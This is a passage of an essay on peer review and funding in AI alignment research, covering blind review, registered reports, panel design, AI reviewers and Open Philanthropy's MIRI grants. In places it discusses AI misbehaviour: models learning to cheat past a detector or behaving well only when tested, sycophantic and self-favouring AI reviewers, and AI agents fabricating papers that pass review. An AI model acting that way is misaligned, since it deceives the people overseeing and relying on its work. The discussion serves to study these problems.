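The most relevant evidence for alignment comes from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that hides authors' names but lets them post preprints. *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) examined submissions whose scores didn't settle the decision. At equal scores, the senior reviewers who made the final decisions accepted papers without an author from a top-25 institution less often. The gap was 3.4 percentage points where a preprint had revealed the authors, and 0.2 points where none had.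 *Who Pays for Open Review?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that ratings at ICLR 2026 rose with the authors' institutional prestige whether or not there was an early preprint, but slightly faster with one. The extra rise was 0.06 to 0.19 points on a ten-point scale, depending on how the researchers combined the authors' prestige, and it wasn't significant when they used only the first author's.

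Authors who post preprints may differ from those who don't, so neither ICLR study proves that the names caused the gap. Zhao and colleagues also gave AI reviewers the same manuscripts with different descriptions of the author. A high reputation raised the ratings from four of the five models by 0.2 to 0.6 points, so anyone who uses AI reviewers should hide names from them too.

*Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (Information Matters, 2022) reports that hiding names can also make reviewers disagree more. The extra disagreement may be worth accepting, because a famous name biases every reviewer in the same direction, and adding reviewers won't remove that error. If the errors that remain after hiding the name are independent, averaging the reviewers' scores will reduce them.

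### Hiding the results

Journals that offer registered reports review a study in two stages. Researchers first submit their question and method, before they have results. If reviewers approve, the journal promises to publish whatever the researchers find, as long as they follow the agreed design. In the second stage, reviewers check only whether the researchers did what they proposed and interpreted the results responsibly.

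*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. If 44% of all studies had positive results and journals published every one of those, a preference for positive results could explain the whole difference only if journals published about 3% of the negative ones. Researchers may also choose the registered format for riskier hypotheses, and in ordinary papers they can try several analyses and report the one that worked.

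Registered reports also seem to be better on average. The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) describes a study in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 matched papers on 19 criteria. The registered reports had higher average ratings on every criterion. The differences were substantial for the rigour of the method and analysis but slight for novelty.

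Neither comparison was randomised, so careful researchers may be more likely to use registered reports. Half of the matched papers in the quality study had the same lead authors as the registered reports, which partly accounts for this, but people may save their best-planned projects for the format. Nosek et al. (2022) proposed a randomised trial in *NSF Science of Science Proposal*. A review of the research in psychology, *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (2026), still found only limited evidence.

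Mahoney assigned his reviewers at random. The recommendations of reviewers who saw no results suggest that hiding results mainly protects papers with unwelcome findings.

Funders already review without seeing results, because a proposal doesn't have any yet. This doesn't fully protect Dev's proposals from Clara, since she can usually tell what he expects to find and can score his question as unimportant. Registered reports have the same weakness, because reviewers judge the importance of the question in the first stage. Hiding the results is more useful for judging methods than for the disputes about relevance that divide alignment researchers.

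Another obstacle is that researchers may not wait for approval before they start, since many experiments on language models take days and reviews take weeks. A journal can instead withhold a finished paper's results from its reviewers so that they can judge the method fairly. But by then it is too late for them to improve the design, and the authors may already have chosen the analysis that made their method look best.

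### Why anonymity often fails in alignment

Even in larger fields, reviewers often work out who wrote an anonymous paper. Bastian notes that in the first two years of the *Functional Ecology* trial, 53% of the reviewers who saw no names guessed who the authors were. In an earlier trial at the medical journal *BMJ*, 42% correctly identified the authors. Tomkins and colleagues cite software that could identify who wrote 40–50% of papers from the text, and 80% when the author had written at least 100 earlier papers.

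Alignment is a small field, and its researchers often discuss an idea in forum posts for months before writing a paper about it. Many also coin their own terms, so a reviewer can search for an unusual phrase and find the author within seconds. Zhao and colleagues found that 38% of the ICLR 2026 papers with a final decision had appeared as preprints before review began.

When reviewers can recognise only well-known authors, they may infer that an unfamiliar paper is by a newcomer. Well-known authors then keep much of their advantage, even though the process looks fair. An organisation can check how often reviewers recognise authors by asking them, after they have submitted their scores, to guess the author and say how sure they are. It shouldn't simply compare the scores of reviewers who guessed correctly with everyone else's, because the reviewers who recognise authors may also know the subject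 best.

Replacing coined terms with plain descriptions would hide the author better. An editor could do this for an essay and ask the author to confirm that the argument hasn't changed. But this takes time, and a coined term sometimes marks a distinction that the plain description loses.

Lorig would replace journals with an open archive, where researchers comment on papers under their own names and vote on them. Alignment forums already work somewhat like this. He concedes that a crowd that sees authors' names may favour famous people even more than a small panel does. He suggests hiding authors' names by default and letting critics use lasting pseudonyms, so that a junior researcher can criticise a senior one and still build a reputation for sound criticism. A fund that wants an independent opinion of a forum post should send reviewers the text without its votes and comments.

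### A staged review form

A form that reveals a work in stages can help even when reviewers guess who wrote it. Someone who isn't reviewing the work prepares the stages. The reviewer submits her scores for each stage, and the form locks them before showing her the next. She can add a revised score later, but only with a reason. Raters in the Center for Open Science's study followed a similar order, judging the question and method first, then the results, and finally the title and abstract.

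The form below covers the hypothetical anti-cheating experiment and an essay by Dev on why such methods will fail.

| Stage | Experimental paper | Conceptual essay |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Question | How useful would the answer be, whichever way it came out? | What would an argument have to establish to answer this question? |
| 2. Method | Are the tasks fresh and the comparison fair? Which results could this method support? | How likely is each premise? Which intermediate steps follow from them? |
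| 3. Lock | The reviewer submits scores for usefulness and method | The reviewer submits a credence for each premise and a score for each step |
| 4. Reveal | She reads the results, then the abstract and discussion | She reads the conclusion, then the whole essay |
| 5. Reversal | Would you accept this method had the result gone the other way? | Would you accept this kind of argument for the opposite conclusion? |
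| 6. Changes | She gives any new score and points to the evidence for it | She names the premise or step she now rejects, and why |

Suppose Dev reviews the experimental paper and gives its method 7 out of 10. He then learns that cheating fell from 20% to 5%, and wants to lower his score to 5. He should lower it if the results section shows that the comparison model had only half as much training, because anyone can check this. But if he doubts that the improvement will last in more capable models, the method score should stay at 7. He should record that doubt in a separate box for his confidence in the conclusion, so that a fund manager weighs it only once.

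The reversal question is based on the experiment by Lord and colleagues in which asking people to imagine the opposite result removed their bias. But answering "no" isn't always a sign of bias. Suppose the cheating detector never raises a false alarm but misses many kinds of cheating. If it still catches the model cheating on 20% of tasks after training, the method has failed to stop cheating. If it catches only 5%, the model may have learned to cheat in ways the detector misses. A reviewer can reasonably accept the 20% result and doubt the 5% result. This is why the second stage asks which results the method could support. If Dev raised the problem at that stage, he can't have invented it as an excuse after seeing a result he disliked.

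Reviewers should also see the experiment's code and records where possible. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of automated research systems in which the auditor detected flaws with 53.7% accuracy from manuscripts alone and 81.5% when it could also see files from the research process. Reviewers can see the code and the planned settings in the second stage, but they can't see the logs until the fourth because the logs contain results.

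Dev's essay has two premises. One is that a much more capable model will be able to tell a test from real use. The other is that training in tests gives the same reward to a model that always behaves well and a model that behaves well only when tested. He concludes that such training can't be trusted to produce a model that always behaves well. Clara sees the premises without the conclusion and gives them credences of 0.8 and 0.9. She then reads the conclusion and thinks the essay is weak.

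Because her credences are locked, she has to say where the argument goes wrong. She might reply that training could still favour the model that always behaves well, because one way of behaving is simpler to learn than two. That is a useful objection, and Dev can answer it. If she instead cuts her credence in the first premise to 0.3 and can't give a new reason, she has probably let the conclusion influence her.

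The reviewer may well have guessed the conclusion from the second premise, so the form hides much less for an essay than for an experiment. Some essays can't be divided at all, such as those that mainly offer a new way of looking at a problem. The reversal question still works for many of them. Suppose an essay argues that nobody has shown the method works on more capable models, so we should expect it to fail. The reversed argument is that nobody has shown it fails on them, so we should expect it to work. A reviewer who accepts only one of these arguments needs a further reason to treat them differently, and can ask the author for it.

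An organisation can also use the recorded changes to help measure the agreement effect. If method scores rise by 0.3 points on average after reviewers see results they expected, and fall by 0.9 after they see results they didn't expect, the gap is 1.2 points. Each change compares two scores from the same reviewer, so it doesn't matter that some reviewers are more generous than others. Part of the gap may be justified, since people look harder for faults in unwelcome results and some of those faults are real. Reviewers may also stick to a mistaken first score to avoid explaining a change. An organisation should therefore try the form on a small batch of papers and have someone check the reasons reviewers give before relying on the figure.

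### When to reveal the track record

Hiding authors' names also removes useful evidence. A fund needs to know whether applicants can carry out their plan, and a reader who can't rerun an experiment has to trust the people who ran it. Ibrahim and colleagues found no evidence that ICLR held authors from less prestigious institutions to a higher standard, judging by measures such as later citations. This may be because the senior reviewers used names as a reasonably accurate clue to quality, a practice that author-blind review is meant to prevent.

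However, knowing the authors' names may add little once several people have read the work. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* describes an experiment in which 530 conference submissions were each reviewed both with and without authors' names. The two sets of ratings predicted eventual publication about equally well. The two processes agreed on only 40% of the top submissions, partly because of noise. Publication is an imperfect test, since journals may favour famous authors too.

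A track record should count for more when reviewers are less able to check the work itself. Suppose 60% of an experienced team's results hold up when someone reruns the experiment, compared with 40% of newcomers' results. If a thorough review is six times as likely to approve a sound result as an unsound one, 90% of the experienced team's approved results will hold up, compared with 80% of the newcomers'. If a quick review is only 1.5 times as likely to approve a sound result, the figures are 69% and 50%. The gap between the teams is therefore 10 points after the thorough review and 19 points after the quick one.

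Reviewers don't need an author's track record to check a proof. If an experiment is too expensive to rerun, they should see the record after their scores for the method are final. For a grant, they should see it after scoring the question and the plan, and use it only for a separate score on whether the team can do the work. A hiring panel needs the record because it is choosing a person, but it can still start with an anonymous sample of each candidate's work.

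A team's track record should consist of things that both camps can check, such as how often its earlier results held up and how it dealt with errors. It should leave out the team's university and supporters, because naming them would bring back the bias that anonymity was meant to remove. A team with no record should get the average for newcomers, not a zero. Someone outside the panel has to know the applicants' names from the start to check for conflicts of interest, because a reviewer who doesn't know whose proposal she is reading can't report that the applicant is her former student.

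## Running a review panel with human and AI reviewers

Even when reviewers can't see who wrote a paper or what it found, whether it is accepted depends heavily on which reviewers it gets. The organisers of the NeurIPS conference tested this in 2014 by sending 166 submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about 43 of them. Twenty-two papers were accepted by both, and each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Had they accepted papers at random at the same rates, they would have disagreed about roughly 64. In 2021, when the conference was more than five times as large, the organisers repeated the experiment with a tenth of the submissions. The committees disagreed about 23% of them, compared with 26% in 2014.

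*Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (Ward, Jones and Bornmann, 2026) analyses 239,521 ratings of 193,128 papers by 12,649 judges on H1 Connect, a website where invited experts recommend published biomedical papers. These judges rate each paper good, very good or exceptional, and can add labels such as "new finding" or "technical advance". In the simplest model, differences in judges' generosity accounted for 26% of the variation in ratings, and differences between papers accounted for 18%. In the most detailed model, which also allowed judges to value the labelled qualities differently, judges accounted for 61% of the variation, and papers and journals together for 7%.

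The 61% is probably too high for an ordinary review panel. The experts on H1 Connect choose which papers to recommend, so weak papers never appear and the rest differ less than ordinary submissions would. A judge with high ratings may be generous, or may recommend only outstanding work. The judges also chose the labels, so if one of them uses "technical advance" only for papers she loves, her ratings will look in the model like a strong preference for technical advances. Still, judges mattered more than papers in every version of the analysis, including one limited to papers with at least two judges.

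Ward and colleagues conclude that "the problem is noise, not bias", but they measured only biases related to the gender and affiliations of authors and judges. If some judges favoured papers that agreed with them, the effect would appear in this analysis as differences between judges. A preference shared by all the judges would appear as a difference between papers and could be mistaken for a difference in quality.

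### What extra reviewers can fix

Averaging several reviewers' scores reduces noise, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives the size of the improvement. Let r be the correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same papers. If reviewers differ only through independent noise, r is also the share of the variation in scores that comes from the papers, and the other 1 − r is noise. Averaging the scores of k reviewers divides the noise by k, so the share that comes from the papers becomes

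r ÷ (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr/(1 + (k − 1)r)

A panel's reliability is the expected correlation between its average scores and those of another panel of the same size. Mahoney's reviewers predicted that their ratings would agree at 0.72, but the actual figure was 0.30. If individual reviewers agree at 0.3, a panel of three has a reliability of 0.56, a panel of five has 0.68 and a panel of ten has 0.81. A fund that wanted 0.9 would need 21 reviewers for every proposal.

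The formula treats everything reviewers have in common, including their mistakes, as information about the papers. In an invented example, paper P supports the claim that anti-cheating training will work on much more capable models, paper Q opposes it, and we know what score each paper deserves.

| | Paper P (supports the claim) | Paper Q (opposes the claim) |
|---|---|---|
| Deserved score | 5.0 | 7.0 |
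| Five believers | 5, 6, 6, 7, 8 (average 6.4) | 4, 5, 6, 6, 7 (average 5.6) |
| Five doubters | 3, 4, 5, 5, 6 (average 4.6) | 6, 7, 7, 8, 9 (average 7.4) |
| Average of all ten | 5.5 | 6.5 |

A fund that asks only believers will wrongly rank P above Q. Recruiting twenty more believers will leave the averages much the same but make the fund more confident in that ranking. The mixed panel ranks the papers correctly, but its averages are still half a point off because the doubters favour their own side less than the believers do.

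A panel that mixes reviewers from two schools of thought can be more accurate than a single-school panel and still look worse, because its members disagree more. Suppose that over many papers the deserved scores have a variance of 1, each school's bias for or against a paper also has a variance of 1, and each reviewer's own noise has a variance of 4. The two schools' biases are exactly opposite and unrelated to quality. With ten reviewers from one school, any two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.33, and the panel's average correlates with the deserved score at 0.65. With five reviewers from each school, the average correlation between two reviewers falls to 0.15, but the panel's correlation with the deserved score rises to 0.85. A fund that keeps the reviewers who agree with one another could easily end up with the less accurate panel.

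### Choosing reviewers and collecting their scores

To balance a panel, a fund needs to know what its reviewers think. Before assigning any proposals, it can ask each reviewer for credences on the two or three disputes that most divide the field, such as whether results on current models carry over to much more capable ones. For each proposal that depends on one of these disputes, it should then choose reviewers from both ends. Two from each side are much better than one, because with a single doubter the fund can't tell whether a low score reflects a view that doubters share or just that reviewer's bad mood.

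A panel doesn't need to give schools of thought seats in proportion to their size, which may depend on who has had money to hire. But a fund can reasonably insist that every reviewer reports other people's work accurately and catches errors that both sides recognise. Adding someone from a neighbouring field, such as a statistician or an economist, also helps. Reviewers who disagree about future models may still share an assumption that an outsider might question, for example that those models will be trained much as today's are.

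If the believers are right about future models, adding doubters to balance the panel makes its average judgment less accurate. The fund usually can't tell in advance which school is right, so it accepts some loss of accuracy if the believers are right to avoid a large shared error if they are wrong.

Reviewers should submit their scores before they see anyone else's. The Unjournal's *Research candidates for evaluation*, a website for choosing papers for public evaluation, has a mode that hides existing scores until the user has rated the paper. Discussion is useful afterwards because one reviewer may have noticed something the others missed. If Dev points out that a quarter of the "fresh" test tasks also appear in the training data, Clara should lower her score for the method. The fund should also keep her original score, so it can tell whether reviewers change their minds because of facts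 like this or because a senior colleague spoke first.

Asking for scores and reasons on each criterion separately also removes some disagreement that isn't about the paper. Suppose Clara and Dev both give a theorem 9 out of 10 for correctness and 3 for usefulness. If Clara thinks correctness should count for 70% of the overall score, she gives the paper 7.2. If Dev thinks usefulness should count for 70%, he gives it 4.8. Their overall scores are 2.4 points apart even though they agree on both criteria. The fund can avoid this by choosing the weights itself and calculating the overall score from the separate ones. When reviewers still disagree about usefulness, the fund should give the decision-maker both schools' averages, since a single figure of 5.5 could describe a mediocre proposal or one that half the panel rated highly and the other half rated poorly.

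### Opponents who work together

Reviewers who disagree can also try an adversarial collaboration, in which they jointly design a study or agree on questions whose answers would show who is right. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 collaboration on AI risk had 22 participants from two groups. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, gave a median 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave a median of 0.12%.

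Neither the sceptics nor the concerned group moved much towards the other's view. One of the best questions they found for testing their disagreement was whether independent evaluators would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. On average, participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about 1 percentage point. The groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% that AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years, for example through extinction or a major fall in population, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of their dispute was therefore about how soon the danger would come.

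This was a small group chosen because they disagreed, so others might be easier to persuade. But a fund that brings Clara and Dev together shouldn't count on consensus. It could get more from them by having them jointly design an experiment. They might agree to apply the anti-cheating method to three successive generations of models, with tasks Dev chooses and a training budget Clara considers fair. Even if they interpret the result differently, neither can later dismiss it over a flaw in the method they could have raised at the start.

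### Who should grade the reviewers

An organisation that pays reviewers or decides whom to invite again needs a way to measure the quality of their reviews. It could ask authors to rate the reviews they receive. Authors have read their own papers more closely than anyone, but they also have the most to gain from a favourable review. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, asked authors, reviewers and senior reviewers at NeurIPS 2022 to rate reviews on a seven-point scale. Authors rated reviews that recommended rejecting their paper 1.4 points lower than reviews that recommended accepting it, after adjustments for the reviews' length and quality.

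Other graders are also unreliable, partly because they favour longer reviews. Goldberg and colleagues padded ten reviews with repeated summaries, copied abstracts and other filler, increasing their average length from 268 words to 755. They showed 458 people who had no connection with the papers either an original or a padded version. The padded reviews scored about half a point higher. Coverage scores rose most, by 0.83 points on a five-point scale, although the padding covered nothing new. Senior reviewers appeared somewhat less impressed by the filler than ordinary reviewers, but they still preferred the longer versions. People grading the same reviews also disagreed about as often as people reviewing the same papers, so having people grade reviews reintroduces the noise that the organisation was trying to measure.

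An organisation could adjust authors' ratings of reviews for the reviewer's verdict, for example by adding 1.4 points to every rating of a negative review. It would have to estimate its own correction, since its authors may resent negative reviews more or less than authors elsewhere. It would be better to grade reviews by the errors they find. Goldberg and colleagues mention an earlier study in which researchers sent out a fictitious manuscript with known flaws. Editors gave somewhat higher ratings to reviews that found more of the flaws, which suggests that their ratings measured the quality of the reviews, though not very precisely.

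A fund could plant two or three errors in a practice proposal and count how many each reviewer finds. It should tell reviewers beforehand that it sometimes does this, and use errors that both schools would recognise. For real papers, someone who doesn't know the reviewer's verdict can mark each specific objection right or wrong. Reviewers then get credit for a correct objection, however brief, but not for long summaries. These methods measure only the ability to find errors, so they are weak evidence of whether a reviewer can recognise an important idea.

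### How good AI reviews are

AI reviewers now do much of this error-finding well. The AAAI conference in 2026 added one AI review, without a score or recommendation, to the human reviews of each of its 22,977 papers. Each AI review cost less than a dollar. The Alignment Journal summarises the results in a post about its plans for AI. In a survey with 5,834 responses, participants rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in finding technical errors. They also complained that the AI reviews were too long, overemphasised minor points and judged novelty and significance poorly. Only 13.8% of reviewers said the AI review had changed their evaluation.

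*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares AI reviews with reviews by well-paid human experts that editors and authors had judged unusually good. The AI reviews were better on every measure King and Worthington could construct. The paper also cites two smaller comparisons with conflicting results. In one, human reviewers of 119 articles in *BMJ Open* raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. In the other, two editors of a cardiology journal, who didn't know which reviews were which, preferred AI reviews of 40 manuscripts on five of seven criteria.

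These results are a good reason to have an AI system check every paper for errors, since people can verify what it finds, but a weaker reason to let it decide which agenda deserves support. Goldberg and colleagues found that people prefer longer reviews, so comparisons that rely on people's ratings of reviews also have to account for length.

Human reviewers already use language models, regardless of the rules. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at ICML 2026, which received 24,661 submissions. Some reviewers could not use language models, while others could use them to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to judge the work. The two policies produced almost identical average scores (3.31 and 3.32) and acceptance rates (27.0% and 26.5%). Reviews under the permissive policy were slightly longer, and senior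 reviewers rated them slightly higher, partly because of the extra length.

In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model anyway. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% admitted at least one forbidden use. The experiment therefore compared two rules and doesn't show how reviewers would behave without AI. Equal averages also don't rule out changes to individual papers' scores, since AI help could have raised half of them by a point and lowered the rest by a point.

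### Flattery, self-preference and copies

Kim and colleagues note that researchers have also looked for sycophancy in AI reviewers, a tendency to say what the user seems to want to hear. An evaluator can test for this by giving a model the same paper in two separate sessions, saying in one that she wrote it and in the other that she expects to reject it. If the scores differ much, she should leave out both remarks and give the model only the paper and the criteria.

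Models may also favour work like their own. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research and found that they preferred their own output to better human work. This matters for alignment because researchers increasingly use the same models to write papers and to review them. If a fund knows which model an applicant used, it should at least use a different one for reviewing, though models from different companies may favour similar work.

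The agreement effect is easier to test in AI reviewers than in people. A fund can write two versions of a paper with opposite results and have the same model score the method in each, using separate sessions so that the model doesn't remember the first version. It can repeat this with a hundred papers in an afternoon. The fund can also ask the model for credences on the disputes that divide the human reviewers. If the model gives 0.8 to the claim that current experiments are informative about future systems, the fund should count it among the reviewers who believe that claim when balancing the panel, even if its reviews sound neutral. The model's developer may also have a commercial interest in the claim, which is another reason to check the model's credence.

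Ten reviews from the same model are not ten independent opinions. The copies vary a little because of randomness in how they generate text, but they have had the same training and will tend to miss the same things. If c is the correlation between the errors of any two copies, then k copies are worth

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)c)

independent reviewers. With a correlation of 0.8, ten copies are worth about 1.2 reviewers, and no number of copies is worth more than 1.25. Telling one copy to act as a sceptic and another as a supporter may bring out more arguments, but it doesn't give either copy new knowledge.

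Nobody has established what c is for reviews of alignment research, and it probably differs between finding algebra mistakes and judging agendas. A fund can make a rough estimate using papers with planted errors. Suppose one copy of a model misses 30% of the errors. If a second copy's failures were independent of the first's, the two together would miss only 9%. If the second copy misses nine out of ten of the errors that the first one missed, together they miss 27%, so the second review adds little. The fund can test a model from another company in the same way.

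Human reviewers who all consult the same model can lose their independence too. If three of them paste in the paper and each repeats the model's main objection, the fund may count one objection three times. The fund should ask reviewers to write down their own objections before they use AI.

### When authors write for the reviewers

An author can now run a draft fifty times through an AI model likely to review it, revising until the objections stop. Some revisions will correct real mistakes, but others will only make the paper look more like those the reviewer approves of. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI agents made up papers without running any experiments and got up to 82% of them past the AI reviewers tested. Some of those reviewers raised concerns about the papers' integrity but still gave them passing scores. In a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals, people were more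 likely to select proposals they considered novel, but GPT-4o was not. Authors who know that an AI system will screen their proposals therefore have a reason to propose safer work.

Liu and colleagues' model, from November 2026, shows how writing for acceptance and superficial reviewing could reinforce each other. In the model, x is the share of authors who aim mainly at acceptance instead of exploring, and y is the share of reviews that rely on superficial signs of quality. The advantage to an author of aiming at acceptance is α + βy, and the advantage to a reviewer of being superficial is γ + κx. In the worrying case, β and κ are both positive. More superficial reviews then increase the advantage of aiming at acceptance, and more papers written for acceptance make careful reviewing more tiring.

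With invented values of α = −0.3, β = 0.6, γ = −0.2 and κ = 0.5, authors do better by aiming at acceptance once more than half of reviews are superficial, and reviewers do better by reviewing superficially once more than 40% of authors aim at acceptance. The field moves towards exploration and careful review if both shares start below these thresholds, and towards aiming at acceptance and superficial review if both start above them, even though nobody wanted that outcome. An author who then goes back to exploring alone will only get more rejections.

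Audits can break the cycle. If random checks of papers' code and data reduced the advantage of aiming at acceptance by 0.35, α would fall to −0.65. Aiming at acceptance would then bring no advantage, even if every review were superficial. Paying reviewers for careful work similarly reduces the advantage of superficial reviewing. Temporary support can also have a lasting effect if it moves the field back below the thresholds. Liu and colleagues present their numbers as illustrations, not as forecasts for any particular conference. An alignment fund could audit a few newly approved projects and announce beforehand that it will.

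### The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal is trying several of these ideas on a small scale. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that it was open for submissions. Its home page then listed four papers under review, for which the journal had found three of the nine reviewers it wanted. According to the home page, the journal pays reviewers, with a bonus for early reviews, and publishes a review summary with every paper. The other features in the table come from plans the founders published before the launch and described as tentative.

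| Feature | Problem it may reduce | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for reviews | Careless or late reviews | Someone has to judge which reviews are good |
| Reviewers' names published on acceptance | Reviews that nobody takes responsibility for | Reviewers of rejected papers stay anonymous |
| A summary written by a reviewer | Readers learn only that a paper got in | One reviewer chooses what to emphasise |
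| An AI report shown only after the first human report | Reviewers adopting the AI's opinion | Reviewers may already have consulted the same model |
| Researchers volunteering to review | Editors choosing only people they know | Volunteers may be a paper's friends or enemies |

The Alignment Journal's earlier post on its policies described a possible payment scheme in which a review of a 20-page paper would earn $500, doubled if it was excellent, plus $100 for each week it arrived early. The reviewer who wrote the summary would get another $300. The founders suggested that the editor, the authors or the other reviewers might decide which reviews were excellent. If authors had a say, a reviewer who recommended rejection could expect to lose money, given what Goldberg and colleagues found. The founders foresaw complaints that payment depended on whether a review was positive, and said they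 might change or scrap the scheme.

Publishing reviewers' names gives only limited protection against bias towards conclusions they share. The founders planned to name reviewers by default when a paper was accepted and keep them anonymous when it was rejected. A reviewer who unfairly rejected a paper because she disliked its conclusion would therefore never have to defend her review under her own name. The founders admitted that good papers could still be rejected this way, and proposed letting a rejected paper's authors publish the exchange so that others could judge the objections. Naming reviewers of rejected papers would discourage unfair reviews more strongly, but junior researchers might then be afraid to criticise senior ones.

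The reviewer-written summary may be the journal's most useful feature for a divided field. The founders tried it at an earlier conference, ODYSSEY, where they offered one reviewer of each accepted paper $100 to write it. They told reviewers to describe a paper's deficiencies instead of calling it weak, so that readers could judge for themselves. In one summary, the reviewer wrote that the theorems relied on strong assumptions and that the paper's value lay in clarifying concepts. A reader from another school can use that information even if she disagrees with the decision to accept. But authors can withdraw a paper if they can't agree with the reviewers on the wording, which gives an editor a reason to soften it. When reviewers from opposed schools disagree about a paper's importance, the journal could publish a short summary from each.

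The planned AI report would come from a specialised service at about $30 a paper. Holding it back until reviewers have submitted their own reports protects their first opinions, as a staged form does. The journal also plans to let reviewers use any AI tools as long as they disclose it, so some of those first opinions may still come partly from a model.

These features mostly improve individual reviews and do little about a preference that all the reviewers share. The early plans left the number and composition of reviewers open. The papers on the home page needed two or three reviewers each. If a single reviewer has a reliability of 0.3, the combined reliability of two is only 0.46. The journal's editors come from several parts of the field, and the full board hears appeals, which may catch some of the worst decisions. If the editors recorded each reviewer's view of the main disputes, they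 could make sure that a paper never went only to reviewers who agree with its position or only to reviewers who disagree with it.

When they announced the Alignment Journal, its founders promised to publish turnaround times, reviewers' workloads and authors' satisfaction. None of these would show whether the reviews are accurate, and authors' satisfaction will partly depend on whether their papers were accepted. The journal could send some submissions to two separate panels, as NeurIPS did, but with 20 papers and a true disagreement rate of 25%, its estimate of that rate could easily be off by 19 percentage points in either direction. Until the journal has more papers, the editors would learn more by reading both panels' reports and working out why they disagreed.

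## Dividing money when reviewers stay divided

Even a well-run panel can end with one reviewer who thinks a proposal is the best submitted and two who think it is worthless. The fund still has to decide how much to give. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, faced this problem with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found in 2000. Open Philanthropy published its reasons in unusual detail, including its doubts.

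### Two grants to MIRI

MIRI's main research programme in 2016, Agent Foundations, looked for mathematical theories of how an ideal agent should reason and make decisions. Open Philanthropy found the work hard to assess because few people outside MIRI had the right background. It asked MIRI for its best recent results and received five, four of them written up as papers. Two of its four technical advisers read each paper, and seven computer science professors and a graduate student reviewed the papers externally. Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand why the agenda might matter.

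Open Philanthropy assessed the work's technical quality separately from its relevance. Most reviewers found the work nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers' discussion suggested it was about what an "intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. One paper, on software that reasons about its own proofs, was an exception. The advisers mostly doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing risk. They strongly agreed that the work was unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called its overall conclusion on relevance "particularly tentative".

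Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have met most of MIRI's needs. One reason for the grant was that Open Philanthropy's own assessment might be wrong. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, was also the most optimistic about MIRI. Open Philanthropy also credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem early, and thought the field would benefit from people with unusual views. It believed there was a case for any amount between nothing and $1.5 million a year, and chose the figure that best signalled its attitude.

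In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The main new evidence was a machine-learning researcher's very favourable review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning reasonable probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. This was the fifth result from 2016, which only Dewey and Christiano had reviewed because MIRI wanted it kept confidential. The new reviewer, whom Open Philanthropy didn't name, was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in machine learning. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody comparable who was so excited about MIRI's work.

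Open Philanthropy was still sceptical after weighing its advisers' opinions, but it now saw a stronger case that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach.

### MIRI's reply and the critics

Before the 2016 reviews, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, forecast the results in writing. He published the forecasts in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016). Depending on the paper, he gave an 8% to 25% chance that an external reviewer would call it good. For "Inductive Coherence", he gave a 45% chance that an adviser would see good progress on MIRI's own agenda, but only a 20% chance that the adviser would rate it good for reducing AI risk.

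He expected cool reviews of two of the papers because, he wrote, neither was very interesting alone. One described a way to assign probabilities that respects logical relations, so that claims known to be mutually exclusive never add up to more than 1. The other described a way to learn from patterns, such as the frequencies of the digits of π. MIRI was interested because the simple methods for the two tasks were incompatible, and work on reconciling them led to logical induction. In a later discussion under a MIRI fundraising post, he said that one of the proofs had taken less than a week, and that the hard part had been working out what to prove. A reviewer who scores one paper at a time will miss a contribution of this kind.

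Soares traced most of the dispute over relevance to two beliefs. Compared with the advisers, he thought it would be harder to align very capable AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and easier to use basic research to influence what kind of advanced AI people build first. Reviewing the proofs more carefully couldn't settle either question.

MIRI had also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that prediction was right, the reviews were weak evidence. Suppose the chance of an unimpressed panel was 80% if MIRI had made substantial progress and 90% if it hadn't. A funder who was 50% confident that MIRI had made such progress should drop only to 47% after learning that the panel was unimpressed.

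A commenter named Gregory found this defence hard to accept. Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before, and he struggled to imagine a fairer hearing. He thought that if even they remained unconvinced, the better explanation was that MIRI was on the wrong track or wasn't doing much good research. He bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI's research would be no more favourable, and lost. The outcome depended on the funder's opinion, so the bet didn't settle who was right about the research.

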